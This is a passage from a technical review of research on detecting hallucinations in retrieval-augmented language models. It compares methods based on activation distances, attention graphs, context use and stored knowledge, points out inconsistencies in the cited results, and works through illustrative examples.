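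The bootstrap, which turns each raw distance into a p-value, cannot explain the reversal on its own, because the reversal also appears without it. The later version also reports results for the raw MMD, with a larger value taken as the sign of hallucination. On SQuAD, the raw MMD scored 0.88 for Mistral-7B, 0.76 for Llama-2 7B and 0.92 for Llama-2 13B, only slightly below the scores with the bootstrap.

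The kernel is a more serious candidate. The later version replaces the negative distance with the Laplace kernel, which can reverse the order of two responses even if their vectors stay the same. As in the earlier examples, let each vector be a single number and let the prompt tokens lie at 0 and 2. One response has both tokens at 4, and the other has tokens at 5 and 7. The unbiased estimates of the squared MMD are:

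| Response | Negative distance, $q = 1$ | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|
| {4, 4} | 4 | 0.86 |
| {5, 7} | 6 | 0.60 |

The response at 4 is closer to the prompt under the negative distance but further away under the Laplace kernel. Its two tokens coincide, so they are as similar to each other as possible, and the Laplace kernel gives this tightness more weight, relative to the gap between response and prompt, than the negative distance does. If the vectors of hallucinated answers were nearer to the prompt but more tightly bunched than those of grounded answers, the change of kernel alone could produce the reversal. The later version doesn't compare kernels, so it doesn't show whether this happens in practice.

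The data split also changed between versions, which could affect the size of the scores but is less likely to reverse a near-perfect result. A mistake in one of the versions could also explain the reversal, and the repeated XSum column shows that at least one error got into the later tables.

A direct test would be to apply both kernels to the same answers and check, for all 1,024 heads, whether hallucinated answers are closer to the prompt or further from it. The released code makes this feasible. Until someone runs the test, it is not established that hallucinated answers are generally closer or generally further, even for Llama-2 7B.

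### Distance from the question and distance from the context

Both versions treat the prompt as one set of tokens, although it contains both a question and a context. An answer can be close to one and far from the other. For example, a model asked what the exhibition displays might reply, "The exhibition displays several interesting things." This repeats the question and takes almost nothing from the context.

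Because the context is usually much longer than the question, it mostly determines a response's distance from the prompt. The SQuAD prompts for Llama-2 7B average 258 tokens, so a 15-token question would contribute about 6% of the vectors. Suppose that 94 context tokens lie at 0 on a line and 6 question tokens lie at 10. A response at the context's position is on average 0.6 away from the prompt tokens, while a response at the question's position is on average 9.4 away.

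So a finding that hallucinated answers stay close to the question would fit the later version of the paper better than the June version. One example is Duan, Yang and Tam's HaluEval result with the source text, described earlier.

Inside a model, the question and the context passage are hard to separate completely. If the question comes after the passage, its tokens can attend to the passage, and their vectors will contain information from it. An answer's vectors can then resemble the question's because both draw on the same sentence of the passage. One way to avoid this is to encode the question, passage and answer separately with a different model.

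### The Semantic Grounding Index

Javier Marín, an independent researcher, took this approach in *Semantic Grounding Index* (2025). He used sentence encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The encoders process only the finished texts, not the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so the index is evidence about the wording of hallucinated answers and only indirectly about what happens inside the model.

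For a question $q$, a context $c$ and a response $r$, the index is a ratio of two angles:

$$\mathrm{SGI} = \frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)} .$$

The index is the angle between the response and the question divided by the angle between the response and the context. If an encoder places an answer about the museum 50° from the question and 40° from the passage, the index is 50/40 = 1.25. An answer 40° from the question and 50° from the passage has an index of 0.8. Values above 1 mean that the answer is closer to the context than to the question, and values below 1 mean the reverse.

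Marín hypothesizes that hallucinated answers stay close to the question because the model fails to use the context. He calls this semantic laziness. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), the index averaged 1.180 for grounded answers and 0.910 for hallucinated ones on HaluEval, and the AUROC averaged 0.805 across five encoders. The 2025 paper gives almost the same values, 1.188, 0.913 and 0.806. However, the 2026 paper lists these three averages as the results of a single encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so it seems to contain a copying error here as well. The error barely affects the overall averages.

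The scores from different encoders correlated strongly, at 0.85 on average. Marín infers that the index captures a property of the texts rather than a quirk of one encoder. This is reasonable, but it does not show that the property is grounding. In HaluEval's pairs, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers but not the grounded ones, so the encoders could all be responding to who wrote the answer. Marín also warns that hallucinations in real use may look different from these.

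The angle between the question and the context limits how much the index can vary. If they are only 10° apart, an answer 50° from the context must be between 40° and 60° from the question, so its index must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If they are 60° apart, the same answer can have an index anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2. Marín therefore predicted that the index would separate answers better when this angle was larger. When he divided the HaluEval examples into thirds by the angle, the AUROC rose from 0.721 to 0.768 and then to 0.832.

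The result fits the prediction but gives limited support to the idea of laziness, because the geometry implies only that the index can vary more, not that hallucinated answers should stay near the question. The index also worked better for long responses, with an AUROC of 0.893 for the longest third and 0.771 for the shortest.

Marín also analyzed the angle to the question and the angle to the context separately, measuring the difference between grounded and hallucinated answers in standard deviations. The difference was between 1.39 and 1.62 for the angle to the question, depending on the encoder, and between 0.38 and 0.45 for the angle to the context. He concludes that hallucinated answers stand out mainly because they are close to the question, and much less because they are far from the context.

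But Marín's later results conflict with this. If the angles roughly follow bell curves, differences of 1.39 to 1.62 standard deviations mean that the grounded answer is further from the question in about 84% to 87% of HaluEval pairs. In the May 2026 version of the taxonomy paper, Marín reports that the grounded answer is *nearer* to the question in 88% to 97% of pairs from the same dataset. That version still gives the averages of 1.180 and 0.910 for the index.

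The 2025 paper has another oddity. Marín sorted the answers into ten groups by their index. About 65% were hallucinated in the group with the highest values, and the share rose steadily to about 100% in the group with the lowest. This would mean that at least 65% of the whole sample was hallucinated, although HaluEval pairs every right answer with one made-up answer. The claim that hallucinated answers stay close to the question therefore needs independent replication before it can help settle the dispute over activations.

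Marín cites the June 2025 result of Oblovatny and colleagues as consistent with semantic laziness. The match was always loose, because that result concerned the whole prompt, which is mostly context. Oblovatny and colleagues have since reported the opposite result.

### Three types of hallucination

In the taxonomy paper, Marín argues that hallucinations differ in where they lie relative to the question, the context and the region of plausible answers. He distinguishes three types:

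- **Type I, unfaithfulness.** The model ignores the context and answers from its parametric knowledge. Marín predicts that the answer stays near the question and has an index below 1.
- **Type II, confabulation.** The model invents something foreign to the topic. One of his examples is the claim that FDIC, the name of the US agency that insures bank deposits, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". He predicts that the answer leaves the region of plausible answers.
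- **Type III, factual error.** The model gets a detail wrong within the right frame, for example by giving $500,000 as the limit for insured deposits. He predicts that the answer lies among the correct ones, so that geometry cannot detect it.

If these predictions are right, whether hallucinated answers are closer to the question or further from it would depend on their type. Type I would be closer, Type II would move in an unrelated direction, and Type III would show no shift. The average over a dataset would depend on how many of each type it contained.

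For the second type, Marín uses the Directional Grounding Index, which needs no context. The encoder turns the question and the answer into vectors of length one, and subtracting the question's vector from the answer's gives the direction from question to answer. Marín averages this direction over many grounded question-answer pairs and scores a new answer by the cosine between its direction and the average. An answer gets a low score when its direction is unusual for a grounded answer.

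He tested this on 142 questions about finance, medicine and law, each with one grounded answer and one confabulation he wrote by hand. The AUROC was 0.96. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the grounded answers, so the score may partly reflect differences between human and model writing.

The direction that worked for one benchmark did not work for others. In the January 2026 version, the measure reached an AUROC of 0.99 on HaluEval's questions and 0.68 on its dialogues when Marín took the average direction from the same set. When he took it from a different benchmark, the AUROC averaged 0.50. He attributes this to the way models write when told to make things up.

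Marín tested the third type on TruthfulQA. Its questions come without a context, so Marín could not compute the ratio and used only the angle between question and answer. True answers were 0.782 radians from the question on average and false ones 0.763, a difference of about one degree. The AUROC was 0.478, close to guessing. The Directional Grounding Index had an AUROC of 0.76 in the January version, where Marín took the average direction from TruthfulQA itself, but 0.535 in the May version, which is also close to guessing.

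Marín considers this failure unavoidable. Sentence encoders learn from which words and sentences appear together, and a false statement can appear in nearly the same contexts as a true one. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" therefore get similar vectors. This argument is plausible for encoders that process the answer alone, but it does not directly apply to the activations of a language model, which processes the answer together with the passage and can compare the two.

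He also suggests that the problem disappears once a context is available, because a wrong deposit limit would then contradict the supplied text and count as a Type I error, which the Semantic Grounding Index could detect. This is doubtful for small errors. "Two notebooks that Curie kept in Paris" and "Six notebooks that Curie kept in Paris" differ in one word, so an encoder will probably place them at nearly the same angles to both the question and the passage, even though the passage contradicts "six".

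## How does the model's use of the context differ?

A common explanation of hallucination is that the model relies too little on the supplied text and too much on knowledge stored in its parameters. The Nobel answer to the museum question is a likely example. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls this parametric leakage and attributes most unsupported answers to it.

*LUMINA*, by Samuel Yeh, Sharon Li and Tanwi Mallick, states the hypothesis more exactly: if the retrieved documents are relevant and contain enough to answer the question, an answer is more likely to be a hallucination when the model uses its stored knowledge much more than the context. The condition on the documents matters because a model with inadequate documents can only refuse or rely on its stored knowledge.

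If the hypothesis is right, hallucinated answers should score lower than grounded ones on measures of context use and higher on measures of stored knowledge, within each task and for most models. Replacing the passage should also change hallucinated claims less than grounded ones. Hallucinations in which the model relies heavily on the passage but misuses it would be evidence against the hypothesis. "Six notebooks" may be such a case, because the model could have copied the number from "six weeks" without using outside knowledge.

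### Attention as a graph

The detector of Bazarova and colleagues, called TOHA, measures how firmly the response is attached to the prompt in the attention map. For one attention head, it works as follows:

1. Treat every token as a point, and connect each pair of tokens by an edge of length 1 − *w*, where *w* is the attention weight between them. Strong attention gives a short edge.
2. Set all distances between prompt tokens to zero, so that the prompt acts as a single block.
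3. Find the cheapest set of edges that attaches every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. Mathematicians call this a minimum spanning forest.
4. Add up the lengths of these edges and divide by the number of response tokens.

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt has two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the response has two tokens, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a head has these attention weights:

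| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $r_1$ | itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.7 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
| $r_2$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The shortest edge from $r_1$ to the prompt goes to $p_1$ and has length 0.3. The edges from $r_2$ to the prompt have lengths 0.9 and 0.8, so $r_2$ attaches through $r_1$ instead, with an edge of length 0.4. The forest therefore has a total length of 0.7, or 0.35 per response token.

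Now suppose that both response tokens give a weight of 0.3 to each prompt token, and $r_2$ also gives 0.3 to $r_1$. Every edge then has length 0.7, so the score doubles to 0.7, even though the response tokens give the prompt 60% of their attention on average, up from 55%. A high TOHA score therefore means that no single earlier token receives much attention, but the model may still attend just as much, or more, to the prompt as a whole.

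Bazarova and colleagues score an answer by averaging the results of up to ten heads, chosen with labelled examples by the procedure described earlier. Many of these "hallucination-aware" heads, as they call them, are among the 25 strongest copying heads in the model. A copying head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern of tokens. If there is no earlier occurrence, it tends to attend to the first token of the input.

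Bazarova and colleagues observed that, in the selected heads, response tokens often attend strongly to the first token of the prompt when the answer is hallucinated, and less strongly when it is grounded. This fits the idea that the head had nothing to copy. It is less clear how this attention raises the score, because strong attention to a prompt token makes an edge short. The score can still be higher for hallucinated answers if tokens in grounded answers attend even more strongly to their sources.

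The selection itself favours heads in which hallucinated answers score higher. The link to copying helps with this problem because copying heads can be identified without hallucination labels. Bazarova and colleagues also tried the four strongest copying heads. With these heads, the AUROC for Llama-2 7B was 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on the RAGTruth questions, almost as high as with the selected heads. For Mistral-7B, it was 0.77 and 0.66. So, at least in copying heads, weaker attachment to the prompt is associated with hallucination even when the heads weren't selected for that association.

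With selected heads, the AUROC was:

| | SQuAD | CoQA | RAGTruth, questions | RAGTruth, summaries | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.84 | – | – | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.79 | – | – | 0.69 |

On CoQA, these scores are well above those for the distance between head outputs, which ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 for the first three models. But as with that distance, the results are strong for short answers and weak for long ones. Bazarova and colleagues explain that hallucinated tokens make up only a small part of a long answer, so an average over all tokens hides them. For Llama-2 7B, the token-uncertainty baseline did as well as TOHA on the RAGTruth questions (0.65) and slightly better on the summaries (0.59).

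Bazarova and colleagues also chose heads of Mistral-7B on one dataset and tested them on another. On both summary datasets, the AUROC did not differ significantly from that of heads chosen on the same dataset. This is weak evidence that the heads transfer, because TOHA does not perform well on summaries and the results varied widely across the five runs. It is better evidence that the same heads were repeatedly among the best on three datasets.

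### The amount of attention and its pattern

A more direct measure of context use is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. Lookback Lens, an earlier detector, computes this share for each head and each response token. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average attention per prompt token, divided by the sum of that average and the average attention per earlier response token.

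When Bazarova and colleagues replaced their own score with this ratio but chose heads the same way, the AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.90 to 0.76 for Llama-2 7B and from 0.79 to 0.71 for Qwen2.5-7B. Where the attention goes therefore seems to distinguish hallucinated from grounded outputs better than the share of it that goes to the prompt.

Frasca and colleagues reached a similar result with a neural network that takes the whole attention graph as input. They trained it to predict which tokens were hallucinated when Llama-2 7B answered questions from documents and summarized news. With attention alone, its AUROC was 0.75 on both datasets. The best classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.73 and 0.71, and adding hidden states to the attention graph lowered the network's score. But the network detected gender bias and arithmetic errors in Mistral-7B best when it had both attention and hidden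 states. This suggests that attention is most informative when the error concerns a supplied text, although the two groups of experiments also used different models, and one scored tokens while the other scored whole answers.

### Separate scores for context and stored knowledge

Attention measures cover only one half of the hypothesis. ReDeEP, which Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to score both halves. Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, describes its two components:

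- The **External Context Score** uses copying heads. For each response token, it takes the context tokens that receive the most attention and measures how similar their vectors are to that of the response token.
- The **Parametric Knowledge Score** uses feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's factual memory. It converts the hidden state before and after such a layer into probabilities for the next token, and measures how much the layer changed them.

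ReDeEP then combines the scores in a weighted sum, which rates a response as more likely to be hallucinated when the knowledge score is high and the context score is low. Yeh and colleagues object that the method requires choosing heads and layers carefully for each model and dataset. They also point out that a score may predict hallucination without measuring what its name suggests.

The LUMINA method measures context use by having the model process the same question and answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones. For each response token, LUMINA compares the two sets of next-token probabilities. If the museum passage makes "Two" almost certain and a passage about football makes it unlikely, "Two" gets a high context score. The word "physics" after "who won Nobel Prizes in" may be likely with either passage, so it gets a low score.

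LUMINA measures the change with the maximum mean discrepancy, applied to the vectors that represent words in the model's vocabulary. With its cosine-based kernel, this discrepancy reduces to a distance between two average vectors. The measured change from certainty about "two" to certainty about "six" would therefore be small if the model represents the two numbers by similar vectors.

The knowledge score measures how late the model settles on its prediction. At each layer $l$, LUMINA converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities. If $p_l$ is the probability at that layer of the token that is most likely in the end, $p$ is its final probability, and $H_l$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of the layer's prediction, the score is

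$$R = \frac{\sum_l l\,\bigl(1-\min\{p_l/p,\,1\}\bigr)}{\sum_l l/H_l},$$

where the sums cover every layer except the last. A layer at which the token has reached only half its final probability adds $0.5\,l$ to the numerator. Yeh and colleagues reason that if the prediction is still changing in late layers, the model is adding more of its own knowledge. The final hallucination score gives equal weight to the knowledge score and the negative of the context score, and averages the result over all response tokens.

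Yeh and colleagues tested whether the scores measure what they should by making four predictions. They expected context use to be higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. They expected use of stored knowledge to be higher without documents, and higher for descriptions written from structured data than for summaries. All four predictions held for all four models. But the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even small average differences statistically significant. The results therefore do not show that the scores are accurate for a single answer.

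Another weakness of the knowledge score is that attention also adds to the hidden state at every layer, so a late change in the prediction could come from information in the passage. The score also rises when the layers' predictions are more uncertain, and uncertainty may predict hallucination for other reasons. When Yeh and colleagues kept only the uncertainty part of the formula, LUMINA's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.84 for Llama-2 13B and from 0.77 to 0.67 for Mistral-7B.

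The table compares LUMINA with ReDeEP and length-normalised entropy, a simple measure of token uncertainty. All values are AUROCs from Yeh and colleagues.

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RAGTruth** | | | | |
| LUMINA | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Token uncertainty | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| **HalluRAG** | | | | |
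| LUMINA | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | 0.99 |
| ReDeEP | 0.68 | 0.76 | – | 0.79 |
| Token uncertainty | 0.91 | 0.78 | – | 0.92 |

The precision and recall figures in the HalluRAG paper imply that its impressive-looking results come from a test set of only about 79 answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 were hallucinated for the three models. On the larger RAGTruth set, LUMINA clearly beats token uncertainty for the two Llama-2 models but only barely for Mistral-7B.

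Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone for every model, which supports the idea that both context and stored knowledge matter. But LUMINA also works when one model scores another's answers, and Llama-2 7B detected hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers at least as well as Llama-3-8B did. In that case the scores measure how well the finished answer fits the passage when a second model processes both, not how the model that wrote the answer used its context.

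### Why ReDeEP's results differ

ReDeEP does far worse in experiments by Bazarova and colleagues. Its AUROC on the RAGTruth questions was 0.54 for both Mistral-7B and Llama-2 7B, and 0.62 for Llama-2 13B. On the summaries it was between 0.47 and 0.52, and on SQuAD it was below 0.5 for four of the five models.

ReDeEP's large drop in score appears when the tasks in RAGTruth are separated. When Bazarova and colleagues ran it on all of RAGTruth at once, it scored 0.68 for Llama-2 7B and 0.77 for Llama-2 13B, fairly close to the 0.73 and 0.81 that Yeh and colleagues found, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

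Pooling tasks can raise an AUROC because models hallucinate more often on some tasks than on others. Suppose 70 of 100 business descriptions contain hallucinations, but only 30 of 100 summaries do. A score of 1 for every description and 0 for every summary would have an AUROC of 0.70 on the pooled data, even though it would not separate hallucinated from grounded outputs within either task.

Something like this probably happens in RAGTruth. In Oblovatny and colleagues' data for Llama-2 13B, 40% of the answers to questions and 31% of the summaries were hallucinated. The share in LUMINA's pooled test set for the same model was 46%. If the two datasets are similar, the share must have been higher than 46% for the remaining task, describing businesses from structured data. LUMINA's knowledge score was also higher for that task than for summaries in its validation tests. A score of this kind can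 therefore be better at detecting hallucinations partly because it differs between tasks.

The same problem affects the other methods. TOHA scored 0.70 and 0.80 on the pooled data for the two Llama-2 models, but between 0.56 and 0.67 on the separate tasks. LUMINA's RAGTruth results are all pooled, although Yeh and colleagues themselves recommend judging each task separately. They had GPT-5 classify a sample of 50 hallucinations that LUMINA missed, and 64% were in summaries whose mostly grounded text kept the average score low.

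ReDeEP's poor results on SQuAD may come from the choice of heads and layers. Pooling tasks does not explain them, because SQuAD has only one task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.39, so the supposed signs of hallucination were more common in grounded answers.

### Facts supplied as lists and tables

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied contexts made of short facts from a database, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". They gave 5,000 questions about films to Llama-2 7B. Each question came with up to 20 such facts, including those needed for the answer. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it overlapped too little with the correct answer.

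They defined two measures:

- **Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR)** is the attention that answer tokens give to the facts on the shortest path from the question to the right answer, minus the attention they give to everything else. Li and colleagues average it over all heads and layers, and it ranges from −1 to 1.
- **Semantic Alignment Score (SAS)** compares the hidden state of each answer token near the end of the model with the vectors for the relevant facts. It takes the highest cosine similarity for each token and averages these values over the answer.

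On average, hallucinated answers had higher SSR and lower SAS. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's attention concentrates on shortcuts while its internal representations drift away from the supplied facts. The differences were statistically significant but small. The absolute correlation with the hallucination label was 0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS, so even SAS accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the label.

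Splitting the answers at the median of each measure gives a less uniform picture. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers in each group, for questions that need one fact, questions that need a chain of two, and questions about tables:

| | One fact | Two facts | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| High SSR, high SAS | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| Low SSR, high SAS | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| Low SSR, low SAS | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |
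| High SSR, low SAS | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |

The predicted combination of concentrated attention and weak alignment had the highest hallucination rate only on questions that need two facts. On questions that need one fact, the rate was highest when weak alignment occurred with broader attention. Li and colleagues regard alignment as the more stable sign because the lowest rate was always in a group with strong alignment (high SAS) and the highest in a group with weak alignment (low SAS). But on two-fact questions, concentrated attention made a larger difference than weak alignment.

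The word "shortcut" is also questionable. For a question about when a film came out, the shortest path is the fact that states its release year. A model that attends to that fact is attending to the evidence, and a good answer may need nothing else. It is also unclear whether low SAS reflects a failure of the feed-forward layers, as Li and colleagues suggest, because the hidden state also contains everything that attention has added.

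A classifier that used both measures reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-2 7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. This version would not work in practice, because finding the shortest path requires knowing the right answer. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational, and it does not show whether weak alignment causes hallucination or is just more common on difficult questions.

### Impaired context sharing

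Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, looked for bottlenecks in attention graphs, places where information from many tokens has to pass through one. They used Forman–Ricci curvature, a quantity from geometry that is lower for a connection when information has few good alternative routes around it. They also measured how widely each head spreads its attention and how much tokens attend to themselves.

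In the last layer, hallucinated answers tended to have lower curvature in all four models. The other patterns differed:

- In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more spread out for hallucinated answers.
- In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, its spread hardly changed, but in many heads tokens attended more to themselves.

Simple classifiers trained on these features reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.85.

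Jalilifard and colleagues interpret both patterns as impaired context sharing. This makes the idea hard to refute, since attention that is too broad or too narrow counts as support. Their evidence is also only indirectly about grounding, because the questions came from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open without a source passage, so "context" here means the question and the earlier part of the answer. A model that does not know an answer might show the same patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot tell missing knowledge from impaired context sharing.

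The differences between models still matter for TOHA. More diffuse attention lengthens the edges in TOHA's graph, so its score should rise for hallucinated answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This is less clear for Phi-4. Jalilifard and colleagues also point out that response tokens can have strong links to irrelevant parts of the prompt, in which case TOHA would score the answer as well attached to the prompt.

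### Why attention does not prove use

The "six notebooks" answer illustrates that objection. An attention head might attend strongly from "Six" in the answer to "six" in the passage's phrase "six weeks". Its attention map would then show strong attention to the passage, even though the answer is wrong.

Attention to the right word does not guarantee that the model uses it. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token of the input, whose vector has length 0.1, and 10% to "two", whose vector has length 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09, while "two" contributes one of length 0.2 despite receiving a ninth as much attention.

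Attention weights also refer to positions, but information moves between positions. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "notebooks" may contain information about how many there are, and the hidden state at the final full stop may contain a rough summary of the sentence, so a head that attends to either could be retrieving the number. Later layers can also outweigh whatever a head retrieves. In Li and colleagues' one-fact experiment, answers with relatively broad attention and weak alignment had the highest hallucination rate, as one would expect if the model attends to the facts without using them.

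A better test of use is to change the passage and see whether the answer changes, as LUMINA does with random documents. This shows whether the answer depends on the passage, but an answer can depend on a passage that doesn't support it. If the model took "six" from "six weeks", for example, replacing the passage would make "Six" less likely, so the wrong answer would get a high score for context use.

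### Contexts that contradict known facts

When a passage agrees with a model's stored knowledge, the model's answer could come from either one. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, separated the two with Fakepedia, a dataset of encyclopedia-style passages that imply false statements, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A model asked for the location gives a grounded answer if it says Rome. If it says Paris, it is relying on stored knowledge, and this report counts the answer as hallucinated even though it is true.

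The models had to choose between these two answers, with or without an instruction to rely only on the passage. The percentages of grounded answers were:

| | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 90 |
| Llama-2 7B | 22 | 1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 84 | 70 |
| Llama-2 70B | 90 | 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 1 |

Stored knowledge can therefore override a passage almost completely, but how often this happens depends on the model and the instruction. The figures come from 2023 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Choosing Paris can also be sensible when the model hasn't been told to trust the passage.

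Monea and colleagues then examined GPT2-XL and Llama-2 7B by intervening on their activations, in three steps:

1. They ran the model normally, recorded its internal states and noted the probability of its answer.
2. They replaced the name of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with meaningless special tokens and ran the model again, which changed that probability.
3. They repeated the second run but restored some of the states from the first, and measured how much of the original probability came back.

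If the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 in the first run, 0.2 in the second and 0.5 in the third, the restored states account for half of the drop. Monea and colleagues restored the states of one token at a time across all layers, separately for attention and feed-forward layers.

Restoring the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject had a large effect on answers from stored knowledge. No single location had a strong effect on grounded answers, which suggests that many components contribute to them. A classifier that used the sizes of these effects distinguished the two kinds of answer with 92.8% accuracy for GPT2-XL, on a balanced set where guessing would give 50%. The feed-forward effects at the last subject token were its most useful input.

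This experiment is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a correlation between attention and hallucination, because it shows which parts of the model the answer depends on. It also agrees with earlier work that located factual memory in the feed-forward layers. However, it covers only one-word answers where the passage contradicts a well-known fact. Many hallucinations in RAGTruth add a detail that the passage does not mention, so the passage and the model's memory do not conflict. Monea and colleagues also did not test whether weakening the feed-forward layers would change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

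### More than a trade-off

*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes an experiment that does not fit the hypothesis as it is often understood, which is that a model relies less on stored knowledge when it uses the context more. The experiment gave the model correct intermediate answers as hints for 160 questions, each of which required a chain of three facts.

The first hint raised the measure of confident hallucination from 0.613 to 0.656 when the prompt included retrieved passages. Without passages, the same hint lowered it from 0.594 to 0.534, but that decrease was not statistically significant. If the model simply traded reliance on its memory for reliance on the prompt, one more correct fact in the prompt should have made it rely less on its memory in both cases.

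According to the paper, this happens because the hint fixes the first step of the chain, and the passages provide material that seems to match the model's invented second and third steps. The effect occurred only with both the passages and the partial hint. Here the model may be drawing heavily on both its context and its stored knowledge, so a score that subtracts one from the other could be close to zero.

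## Are hallucinations superficial rephrasing or failures of reasoning?

In June 2025, Oblovatny and colleagues found that hallucinated responses lie closer to their prompts, which they explained as lazy generation. On this view, a model that answers correctly has to find the relevant part of the context, relate it to the question and sometimes draw an inference, and this moves its hidden states away from those of the context. A hallucinating model does little of this and instead reuses the context in a slightly different form, so its hidden states stay close to those of the context.

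Some hallucinations fit this explanation. Asked about the museum, a model might answer, "The exhibition runs in Paris for six weeks." Every part of the answer comes from the passage, but Paris is where Curie kept the notebooks, not where the exhibition is. The explanation would also account for hallucinations that stay on topic. And because every layer adds to the residual stream, a model that does more with a passage could well end up with vectors further from it.

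If the explanation is right, hallucinated answers should reuse more of the context than correct answers do, and correct answers should take more computation.

### Word overlap with the context

The evidence on reuse comes from Oblovatny and colleagues, who compared wording using ROUGE-L precision. This score is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the number of words in the response. Hallucinated and grounded responses had comparable scores for Llama-2 7B, the only model in the comparison.

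Comparing ROUGE-L overlap with the context is a rough control. If the overlap is similar, the difference in distance is probably not just due to one group copying more words. But similar overlap does not show that hallucinated answers rephrase the context more than grounded ones do. If they mainly reused the context, we would expect more overlap. Rephrasing may lower the overlap by changing the words, but then ROUGE-L cannot measure rephrasing, and the comparison is not evidence for or against it.

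The museum answers show that the score is a poor measure of support. "Two notebooks that Curie kept in Paris" scores 1, because all seven words occur in the passage in that order. "Six notebooks that Curie kept in Paris" also scores 1, because the "six" of "six weeks" comes before "notebooks" in the passage. The Nobel answer shares only 4 of its 12 words with the passage in the right order, so it scores 0.33. A group of hallucinated answers that mixes contradictions with baseless additions could therefore have the same average as a group of grounded answers, even if no single hallucinated answer resembled a grounded one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a related problem in evaluating summaries, where a text with a lot of hallucinated content can still get a high ROUGE score.

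### Copying in correct answers

Research on summaries suggests that correct answers often stay closer to the source than hallucinated ones do. According to *FEQA* (2020), summarizers that copy whole sentences are largely faithful, and factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences move further from the source's wording. *He Said, She Said* (2022) compares two systems on 100 conversations. Hallucinations appeared in 5% of the summaries from a system that rewrote the dialogue in the third person and then copied sentences from it, and in 22% of those from a system that wrote summaries freely.

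Copying from a document does not guarantee that the document supports the resulting summary. Maynez and colleagues evaluated a summarizer with a built-in copying mechanism. Of the four machine systems that wrote freely worded summaries, it added outside material least often, but still did so in 63.3% of its summaries. It misused material from the document in 19.9%, compared with 16.9% for the best system on this measure and 7.4% for the journalists' own summaries.

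Whether an answer copies its source is related to, but distinct from, whether the source supports it, so a comparison of grounded and hallucinated answers can easily become a comparison of copied and freely worded ones. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, controlled for this by comparing summarizers at the same level of copying. Several methods meant to improve faithfulness then did not consistently beat the control. Oblovatny and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison for their distances, and matching the average overlap of two groups is a weaker safeguard than matching individual answers.

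The explanation also fits the tasks poorly. Answering a SQuAD question correctly mostly requires finding the right part of the passage and repeating it. If transformation moves hidden states away from the context, correct SQuAD answers should stay close to the context and invented ones should move away, which is the opposite of the June result. The June experiments also included RAGTruth summaries. Faithful summaries rephrase their sources too, so rephrasing cannot distinguish hallucinated summaries from faithful ones.

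Oblovatny and colleagues inferred reasoning effort from distance rather than measuring it, and distance is a poor guide to effort. To say when the exhibition ends, a model has to add six weeks to 3 May, but the vectors for the resulting date might still be close to those for the dates in the passage. Recalling that Curie won two Nobel Prizes may take only a simple association, yet it brings in material that is not in the passage.

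### The explanation after the reversal

Lazy generation was meant to explain the June finding, which the later version of the paper reversed. The natural explanation of the new result is almost the opposite of lazy generation, namely that grounded answers reuse the context while hallucinated answers depart from it. This fits with what Bazarova and colleagues found, that hallucinated answers are less firmly attached to the prompt in copying heads.

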